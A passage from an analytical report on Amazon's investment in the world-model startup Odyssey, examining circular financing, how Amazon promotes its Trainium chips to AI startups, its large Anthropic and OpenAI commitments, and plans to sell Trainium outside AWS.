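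The weakest claim is that Odyssey was replacing Nvidia's chips. Odyssey was adding Trainium to "other chips", and its tools were running on Nvidia's at the time. Choosing AWS as a cloud provider wasn't a rejection of Nvidia either, because AWS owns many Nvidia GPUs and plans to buy many more. If Odyssey moved a job from Crusoe's H200s to H200s at AWS, Crusoe would lose business, but demand for Nvidia's chips would stay the same.

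Odyssey forecast that Trainium would offer industry-leading price performance, but it did not compare the chip with Nvidia's or say it was unhappy with what it had.

A weaker version of the argument is more plausible, that Odyssey no longer wanted to depend on Nvidia alone. It later trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3, which moved an important job to Amazon's chips. The Next Web itself concluded that the move was "diversification, not a divorce". A company that is happy with Nvidia's chips can still want a second supplier, if only to get a better price from Nvidia.

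### The argument that Odyssey took the best terms

The simpler explanation is that Amazon made the best offer, and some evidence suggests its terms were good. The Financial Times reported that Odyssey's partnerships with chip companies will offset some of the heavy cost of training and running its models, but it gave no amounts and did not say which companies would help, or how.

On the 8 June page, Cameron wrote that Odyssey would be among "a small number of companies with access to the latest Trainium chips". He added that no other world model company had received this level of support from Amazon. The first claim is odd, because AWS had opened Trainium3 to all customers six months earlier. Chips may have been so scarce that few customers could get many, or Cameron may have meant a version AWS had not yet released. The claim may also just have been promotional, and Odyssey left it out of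 the 17 June release. The second claim must refer to the amount of support, since Amazon said the same month that Decart, another developer of real-time video models, was also training on Trainium.

There is much less evidence about competing offers, and no other supplier has said that it made one. Odyssey could easily have asked for other quotes, since it was already a customer of Crusoe, had shareholders connected to Nvidia and Google, and was about to have a lot of money to spend.

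It is also hard to tell how much Odyssey's choice reflects good terms rather than a good chip, because a large enough discount can make the weaker chip the better buy. But a discount is of little use if the model runs badly on the chip, and Odyssey had a model running well on Trainium3 by June.

This explanation fits the known facts better than a rejection of Nvidia does. A customer looking for the best price would keep "other chips" in use so that it could move work when prices changed. It would also welcome AMD as a shareholder, since AMD might offer good terms. But the explanation fits almost any deal a startup could have signed, so its fit with this one is weaker evidence for it. It would be wrong if, for example, Odyssey was paying AWS list prices after turning down a cheaper offer for comparable computing.

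### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer and the money comes back to the supplier as sales. FTC staff found this pattern in larger AI partnerships. The companies have not disclosed the terms that would determine whether it applies to Odyssey, but a hypothetical example shows how it would affect Amazon's accounts.

1. Amazon pays $60 million for new shares in Odyssey.
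2. Over the next two years, Odyssey pays AWS $40 million for computing.
3. AWS spends $26 million on the chips, electricity and staff needed to supply it.

At the end, Amazon has spent $46 million more than it received (60 + 26 − 40) and owns shares that cost $60 million.

Amazon's accounts would look better than its cash balance. AWS would report $40 million of revenue and $14 million of profit. The $60 million would not count as an expense, because it bought shares, which are an asset. If Odyssey later failed, Amazon would record the loss on the shares separately from AWS's results, so AWS would still show a profit on Odyssey even though Amazon had lost money overall.

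If Amazon gave Odyssey the same computing as a gift, AWS would report a cost of $26 million and no revenue. Odyssey gets its computing without drawing on other investors' money in both cases, but AWS's results differ by $40 million. Amazon gets shares only when it invests, so how much the two cases differ in substance depends largely on whether those shares are worth what it paid.

US accounting rules deal with part of this problem. If a supplier pays a customer more than the fair value of what it gets in return, it has to deduct the excess from its revenue. If the shares in the example had been worth only $45 million, AWS could report $25 million of revenue rather than $40 million.

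The example also overstates the investment's effect if Odyssey would have bought from AWS anyway. If Odyssey would have spent $30 million there using Natural Capital's money, Amazon's investment added only $10 million in sales. Outsiders rarely know how much of a supplier's revenue came from its own investments, because they can't observe what the customer would have done without them.

The other investors would get money back through sales less directly, if at all. Nvidia earns something when a cloud provider buys more of its GPUs to serve Odyssey, whether or not Nvidia took part in the June round. AMD gets no sales in return until Odyssey uses AMD chips, and Google gets none from GV's investment unless Odyssey rents computing from Google.

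Suppliers have long financed their customers, taking on more risk in exchange for more sales. Carmakers lend people money to buy cars, and makers of aircraft and factory machines do much the same. This is ordinary vendor finance when the customer needs the product, can pay for it from other sources, and gets terms that the supplier's investors can understand.

This arrangement becomes misleading when people mistake the sales for independent demand. Around 2000, the equipment maker Lucent lent heavily to new telephone companies, and its sales looked strong until many of those customers went bankrupt. Lucent then lost both the loans and the buyers. Similarly, an AI supplier that holds shares in a customer can lose both its investment and future revenue if that customer fails.

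Odyssey's payments are too small to distort Amazon's accounts. AWS has more than $100 billion of revenue a year, so $20 million from Odyssey would be less than 0.02% of it. The more realistic danger is that other customers will take Odyssey's choice as stronger evidence for Trainium than it is. In its June article, Amazon wrote that startups building world models "are choosing AWS Trainium over other chips", with Odyssey as the main example, but did not mention that it was investing in the company, which a developer deciding whether to try Trainium would want to know.

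In its Financial Stability Report of November 2026, the Bank of England described AI financing on a much larger scale than Odyssey's as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank was concerned that trouble in one part of the industry could spread more easily to others. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, roughly a thousand times what Odyssey raised.

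The Odyssey deal is certainly opaque, and it may be circular. The best argument against circularity is that a venture firm, Natural Capital, led the round. The lead investor usually negotiates the share price, and Natural Capital sells neither chips nor computing, so it had no reason to overpay to win a customer. If Amazon paid the same price, that is good evidence that it paid fair value. Odyssey also has money from investors who aren't its suppliers. In the example above, they would have contributed $250 million, more than six times the $40 million AWS bill.

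The reply has limits. Natural Capital may have agreed to the price partly because Amazon's support would make Odyssey's computing cheaper, so its judgement may not have been fully independent of Amazon's. The investment and the cloud agreement may also have been a single deal. The Irish Times' version of the Financial Times report described the use of AWS and its chips as "part of the deal", and Cameron wrote on 8 June that Odyssey's progress had led Amazon "to become more than an investor". These phrases suggest that the companies discussed the investment and the cloud agreement together, but they do not show that Odyssey had to spend Amazon's money at AWS.

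Odyssey's round is safer in one important respect than much of what worried the Bank, because Odyssey raised the $310 million by selling shares rather than borrowing. It therefore owes no interest on the money and has no repayment date. If the company failed, its shareholders would lose their investment, and AWS would have to find another customer for the chips.

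## How Amazon wins AI startups to Trainium

Amazon usually keeps more of a customer's money when the customer uses Trainium instead of Nvidia's GPUs. To win customers for Trainium, it invests in them, gives them credits and engineering help, sells their products and publicises their results. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the spending that customers have promised. Odyssey would supply only about 1% of Amazon's chip revenue even if it spent its whole funding round on Trainium in one year, so Amazon probably had other reasons for backing it.

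### Why Amazon wants outside users

In a letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote that he expected Trainium, once in use at scale, to save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending (Amazon, 2026). He also expected it to add "several hundred basis points" to the operating margin on inference, compared with using other companies' chips. If "several hundred" means 400, or four percentage points, AWS would keep an extra $40 million of every $1 billion in inference revenue. Jassy did not show the calculation behind these forecasts.

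Amazon can get part of this saving without persuading anyone to change chips. Customers of Amazon Bedrock pick a model, and AWS picks the hardware, which is now Trainium for most of Bedrock's inference. This helps explain Amazon's April 2026 claim that more than 100,000 customers used Trainium. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the 100 largest US companies have used the chip through Bedrock. Most of these customers have probably never adapted code for it. A company like Odyssey, which trains its own models, has to choose Trainium itself and do the work of moving to it, so Amazon has to persuade it to switch.

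More users also help Amazon recover the cost of designing the chip, which is about the same however many it makes. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) said it had brought in more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, over half of them Trainium. If a generation cost $1 billion to design (an invented figure), the design cost would be about $950 per chip across 1.05 million chips, compared with $10,000 per chip across 100,000.

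Customers also help Amazon find problems in the chip and its software, Neuron. Amazon says its engineers and Anthropic's talk almost daily, about everything from small optimizations to the architecture of future chips. But Anthropic mostly builds language models, and a chip tuned for one customer could serve others badly. Amazon says it built Trainium for many kinds of model, and startups with unusual models are a good test of that. When one of them needs an operation that Neuron lacks, Amazon can add it for every later customer.

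Finally, Amazon wants startups to adopt Trainium before demand for AI spreads. On the July 2026 earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Jassy compared this demand to a barbell, with AI labs using "gobs and gobs of compute" at one end and businesses using AI to cut costs, for instance in customer service, at the other. He expected the middle to eventually become the largest part. It consists of companies' existing software, most of which makes little use of AI so far, and new products from startups. A startup that builds on Trainium now may still be using it when its product is much bigger.

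### How Amazon attracts them

Investment is the most expensive method, but Amazon may get its money back because, unlike a discount, an investment gives it shares that can gain value. Amazon can also pay in stages and attach conditions to the later ones. It will invest the last $20 billion it has offered Anthropic only if certain commercial milestones are met, and OpenAI (2026) said that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*, which relies on GeekWire's reading of securities filings, adds that Amazon's commitment to the $35 billion ends if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends. If this is right, OpenAI has a strong reason to remain a customer at least until it receives the money. Neither Amazon nor Odyssey has mentioned similar conditions in their deal.

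Credits suit companies too small or too new for a large investment. An AWS accelerator programme offered AI startups up to $1 million each in credits, and in 2024 AWS announced $110 million for university researchers who use Trainium. In July 2026 Amazon also offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits to move more of their work to its cloud.

A credit normally costs AWS less than its face value. In its third-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $17.8 billion on AWS sales of $46.0 billion, a margin of about 39%. At that margin, $1 million of computing costs AWS roughly $610,000 to provide. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the credit costs even less. But if another customer would have paid for them, AWS gives up the full $1 million. Jassy described Trainium3 in his letter as "nearly fully-subscribed", so credits for it are probably expensive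 for AWS at the moment.

Engineering help matters most for companies with unusual models. Runway, which makes AI video tools, used Trainium3 to train Praxis-1, a model that selects a robot's next action. According to 金融界, Runway worked with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designers, to cut the delay before each action to 104 milliseconds, more than 30% better than real-time control required. Odyssey needed very little such help, according to Diamant.

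Amazon can't lend chip designers to everyone, so it is also trying to reduce customers' need for them. *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026) announced that Amazon would release TorchNeuron under an open-source licence on 20 October. Outside developers can then read the code that connects PyTorch to the chip and fix problems themselves. Schultz wrote that existing code would run after "a single configuration change and no rewrite". This is probably true of standard models, though not of hand-written CUDA kernels.

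Joint selling appeals to developers that have a product but few business customers. AWS is the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a product for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI plans to run Frontier on some of its Trainium capacity, so AWS can create demand for its own chips by selling OpenAI's product. Poolside, a startup whose models write software, has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. Its models run on Trainium through Bedrock, where AWS customers can find them. Odyssey could do the same if its go-to-market work with AWS ever leads to a Bedrock listing.

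Publicity is Amazon's cheapest way to attract startups. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) named Odyssey twice, once as a company adopting Trainium and once in a list of new AWS agreements. Jassy also mentioned it on the earnings call. Odyssey has 55 employees, and few companies that size are mentioned to the shareholders of a company with $200 billion in quarterly sales. In December Amazon publicised Odyssey again at re:Invent, alongside Runway.

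The publicity helps Odyssey attract customers and investors and helps Amazon attract more startups, so both companies have a reason to pick flattering numbers. 金融界's account of the re:Invent announcements attributes Odyssey's 3.5-fold gain in performance per dollar to Trainium3's support for low-precision numbers, which suggests that much of the gain came from switching to lower precision.

### Anthropic and OpenAI

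Under its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Amazon buys shares in each lab, and the lab promises to spend a large sum at AWS. GeekWire called this "the same playbook". The companies announced the OpenAI agreement in February 2026 and the current Anthropic one in April. They measure chip orders in gigawatts of electrical power, because power often limits how many chips a data centre can hold.

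| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $13 billion, and up to $20 billion more | $15 billion at first, then $35 billion on conditions |
| Spending promised to AWS | More than $100 billion over 10 years | $100 billion over 8 years, added to an earlier $38 billion |
| Trainium capacity | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts |
| Generations covered | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later ones | Trainium3 and Trainium4 |
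| State of use in April 2026 | More than a million Trainium2 chips | Due to start growing in 2027 |

The figures come from the companies' own announcements. Amazon's investments could total $83 billion ($33 billion plus $50 billion), the same total the Financial Times gave in its report on Odyssey.

Anthropic is much better evidence that Trainium works at large scale, because it already depends on the chip. It trains and runs Claude on Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for it. Anthropic expected to have nearly a gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, about a fifth of the maximum in the agreement. It needed the capacity quickly because its annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion to more than $30 billion in roughly four months, and it said demand had hurt reliability at peak hours.

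So far, OpenAI has mostly just promised to use Trainium, in exchange for capacity and a $50 billion investment. The agreement is not yet evidence of how well OpenAI's models run on the chip. OpenAI also needed computing capacity when it was scarce, so it may have accepted a chip that it would not have chosen if it had more options.

### The smaller customers

In its June 2026 article on world models, Amazon named four other startups besides Odyssey. The results it gave for them are thin:

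| Company | Product | Reported gain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decart | Video generated in real time | Four times the performance of "conventional chips" | Decart's own results, repeated by Amazon |
| Neura Robotics | Robots | None stated | – |
| Poolside | Models that write software | Affordable inference for businesses, with no number | Amazon's description |
| Splash Music | Tools for making music | Training costs lower by up to 50% | Amazon, which does not say who measured it |

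No independent tester appears to have checked any of these claims. As with Decart, Amazon did not say which chips Splash Music had used before, and "up to 50%" could describe a single good month. Amazon also chooses which customers to name. A startup that tried Trainium, found the port too difficult and went back to Nvidia would not be among them, so the customers it names can't show how often moves to Trainium succeed.

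Startups use Trainium for a variety of work. Splash Music trains audio models, Decart generates video and Poolside runs language models. In July Amazon added TwelveLabs, Karakuri, Metagenomi Therapeutics and NetoAI, along with Uber and Pinterest. In its written results, Amazon distinguished between companies that were "adopting" Trainium, including Odyssey and Neura Robotics, and others that had made "commitments", including Decart, Poolside and Splash Music. On the call, however, Jassy said they were all adopting it.

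Amazon has also said that customers using its chips saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That total includes savings from Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, which is older than Trainium and has far more users who chose it deliberately, so Trainium's share is unclear.

Decart may no longer be an independent customer. AiSeek's *Amazon plans to sell its in-house AI chips* (2026) says that Amazon has acquired it for $7.5 billion, but AiSeek is a news aggregator, so the report needs confirmation. If so, Amazon paid about five times Odyssey's June valuation for a company that makes a similar product. AiSeek also mentions reports that the purchase could help Amazon with the compatibility of its chips and software, which suggests that Amazon wanted Decart's engineers at least partly for their knowledge of Trainium.

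If Amazon bought Decart, it would own a direct competitor of Odyssey while supplying Odyssey's computing and holding some of its shares, much as AMD will if it completes its purchase of World Labs. Decart's engineers might also get earlier access to new chips than Odyssey's, but any improvements they made to Neuron for real-time video would probably help Odyssey too.

### Odyssey in scale

Amazon confirmed in July that its chip business had passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion, which companies usually calculate by projecting recent sales over a full year. The figure covers Trainium, Graviton and Nitro (a networking and security chip). Amazon doesn't publish Trainium's share.

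The $225 billion figure comes from Amazon's April earnings call. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records Trainium commitments of more than that amount, and The Irish Times carried a Financial Times report that Jassy had told investors of some $225 billion in outstanding contracts. Amazon's written results for the quarter gave the Anthropic and OpenAI commitments in gigawatts and omitted the dollar total. Amazon did not break the total down by customer or year. It covers spending that customers have promised over many years, so it can't be compared directly with the $25 billion.

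If Odyssey spent its entire round on Trainium in one year, it would add

$310 million ÷ $25 billion ≈ 1.2%

to the annual rate of chip revenue. The same sum is 0.14% of the $225 billion. If Trainium brings in half of the chip revenue, the 1.2% becomes about 2.5% of Trainium's own sales. But Odyssey also has to pay its staff and buy other chips, and it presumably wants the money to last for more than a year. Spending of $50 million a year would be 0.2% of Amazon's chip revenue.

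SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs a large cloud company $1.05 an hour. At that rate, $310 million would pay for about 34,000 chips for a year, though Odyssey would get fewer because AWS would charge more. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) quotes Jassy as saying that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. At that pace, AWS installs 34,000 in about five and a half days.

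Odyssey therefore can't do much to spread the cost of designing Trainium. In the example above, with a $1 billion design and 1.05 million chips, another 34,000 chips would lower the design cost per chip from about $950 to about $920. And since Trainium3 was nearly sold out, Amazon could probably have rented the same chips to someone else. Revenue alone is a poor explanation for why Amazon invested in Odyssey, promoted it and offered its engineers' time.

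Odyssey is probably most valuable to Amazon now as an example to other startups. A small company can't learn much from Anthropic's success with Trainium. Odyssey is more like the customers Amazon still has to win, because it is small and had worked mainly with Nvidia's chips. Amazon can cite Odyssey's 80% utilization as proof that such a company can use Trainium well. If that persuades ten others to spend $50 million a year each, Amazon gains $500 million a year, far more than Odyssey itself is likely to pay.

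Besides learning about world models, Amazon gets an early relationship with a company that could need much more computing if robots become widely used. That may not happen, but working with a startup to find out costs Amazon little compared with the roughly $220 billion it expects to spend on capital equipment in 2026.

Amazon can also gain from the shares it holds in startups. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating pre-tax income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. That was more than three times AWS's operating income for the quarter and about twice a full year of chip revenue at the July rate. The gain was almost entirely unrealized, and Amazon subtracted it when calculating its cash flow. Still, it shows that an investment made to win a customer can become worth more than the customer's business. Odyssey would have to grow enormously, as few startups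 do, for Amazon's stake in it to matter in the same way.

### Reliance on two labs and on Nvidia

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI make Trainium look more widely accepted than it is. The two labs' new commitments to AWS total more than $200 billion, and OpenAI's earlier $38 billion brings the sum above the $225 billion of Trainium commitments. Some of that money must be for other products, since Anthropic's agreement also covers Graviton. The exact share for Trainium is unknown, but other customers can't account for much of the $225 billion. This is consistent with Jassy's barbell, in which a few labs do most of the buying.

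This exposes Amazon if either lab runs into trouble. Anthropic's commitment averages about $10 billion a year, a third of its annual revenue rate in April, and it has promised even more to Google. Amazon's investments of up to $83 billion equal roughly two-fifths of the new spending the two labs have promised, so Amazon is helping to fund the demand it reports. Other customers would reduce this risk, but replacing one lab would take several hundred companies of Odyssey's size. Even if each spent $50 million a year, Amazon would need 200 to match Anthropic's $10 billion.

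Amazon's purchases of Nvidia GPUs are the other reason for caution. In April 2026 Amazon said it would deploy more than a million of them, starting that year. In December Garman announced 2 million over two years, and it is unclear whether that figure includes some of the million announced in April. According to Haranas, Garman also said that almost every kind of customer wanted Nvidia's chips, and that many preferred to run them alongside the data and software they already had at AWS.

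A million Nvidia GPUs a year would be a bit under half of the roughly 2.25 million accelerators that AWS installs annually at one every 14 seconds. But counting chips flatters Trainium, because a GB300 has about twice the peak 8-bit speed of a Trainium3 chip. If all the other accelerators were Trainium3, and the GPUs were only as fast as the GB300, Nvidia's chips would still supply about 60% of the new computing power:

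(1.0 × 5) ÷ (1.0 × 5 + 1.25 × 2.5) ≈ 0.62.

Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems would raise the share further. This is a rough estimate, and the mix will change when Trainium4 arrives.

Jassy said in July that AWS would not be able to meet all its demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027, so it has reason to buy every good chip it can get. The purchases are therefore not evidence that customers are rejecting Trainium, though they show that Amazon expects a great many to stay with Nvidia. Jassy said on the call that some would run on Nvidia's chips "for as long as we can foresee".

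Scarcity also makes it harder to tell why customers choose Trainium. Some of the world model builders that Amazon described as choosing it "over other chips" may have done so because they would have had to wait for the others.

In the shareholder letter, Jassy compared Trainium to Graviton. Nearly all cloud software once ran on Intel's processors, and now 98% of AWS's 1,000 largest customers use Graviton. The comparison is encouraging for Amazon, but a customer counts as a Graviton user even if it runs only a little of its work on Graviton. And moving ordinary software to a new processor often takes little more than recompiling it, while a company that has tuned an AI model for Nvidia's GPUs may have to rewrite the parts that most affect its speed.

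### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Until now, developers have only been able to use Trainium by renting it from AWS. Jassy gradually moved towards changing this during 2026. The shareholder letter called it "quite possible" that Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies, and in July Jassy saw "a real chance" of it. According to 鲍, Jassy said in October that customers kept asking for Trainium outside AWS and that Amazon intended to offer it there at the end of 2027. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) gives the same timing.

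Xie and colleagues trace the plan to December 2025, when Amazon moved Annapurna Labs into a separate organisation under Peter DeSantis, who reports to Jassy rather than to the head of AWS. They say the chip group now has its own profit and loss, so it can gain from a sale even if AWS loses a rental. They think Amazon can make a strong case to buyers because it could undercut the very large markups other chip sellers charge.

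Direct sales would also change the chip business's reported revenue. Suppose AWS can rent out a chip for $10,000 a year, or Amazon can sell it for $30,000. The sale brings in three times as much revenue in the first year, but renting brings in $50,000 over five years, out of which AWS has to pay for the building and electricity. This helps explain Jassy's estimate that the chip business would have had annual revenue of about $50 billion as a separate company, instead of $20 billion. He assumed that it sold every chip it made in 2026, including to AWS. Much of the $50 billion would therefore be payments from one part of Amazon to another, though AiSeek's headline presents it as potential revenue from the new plan.

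The main effect for customers would be that they could choose Trainium without also choosing AWS. A large company could put Trainium racks in its own data centre. A smaller cloud provider could buy them and rent them out, which would matter more to a startup without a data centre. If a provider like Crusoe offered Trainium, Odyssey could leave AWS and run its Neuron code there without rewriting its models for another chip. Odyssey would still depend on Amazon for the hardware and software, but AWS would have to compete for Odyssey's business on price and service.

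It would then also be easier to see what customers think of Trainium, because a company that paid cash for Trainium machines and ran them outside Amazon's data centres would be less likely to have chosen the chip for the sake of AWS, credits or an investment.

The separation may be only partial at first, because developers who want the newest chip may still have to rent it from Amazon. Xie and colleagues expect Amazon to sell Trainium3, which will be about two years old by the end of 2027, and AWS plans to have Trainium4 in production by then. Supply could also be a problem, because as long as AWS has more demand than capacity, Amazon could rent out any rack instead of selling it, unless AWS lacks the power or space for it. Amazon has given no price, and a high one would leave most startups renting from AWS.
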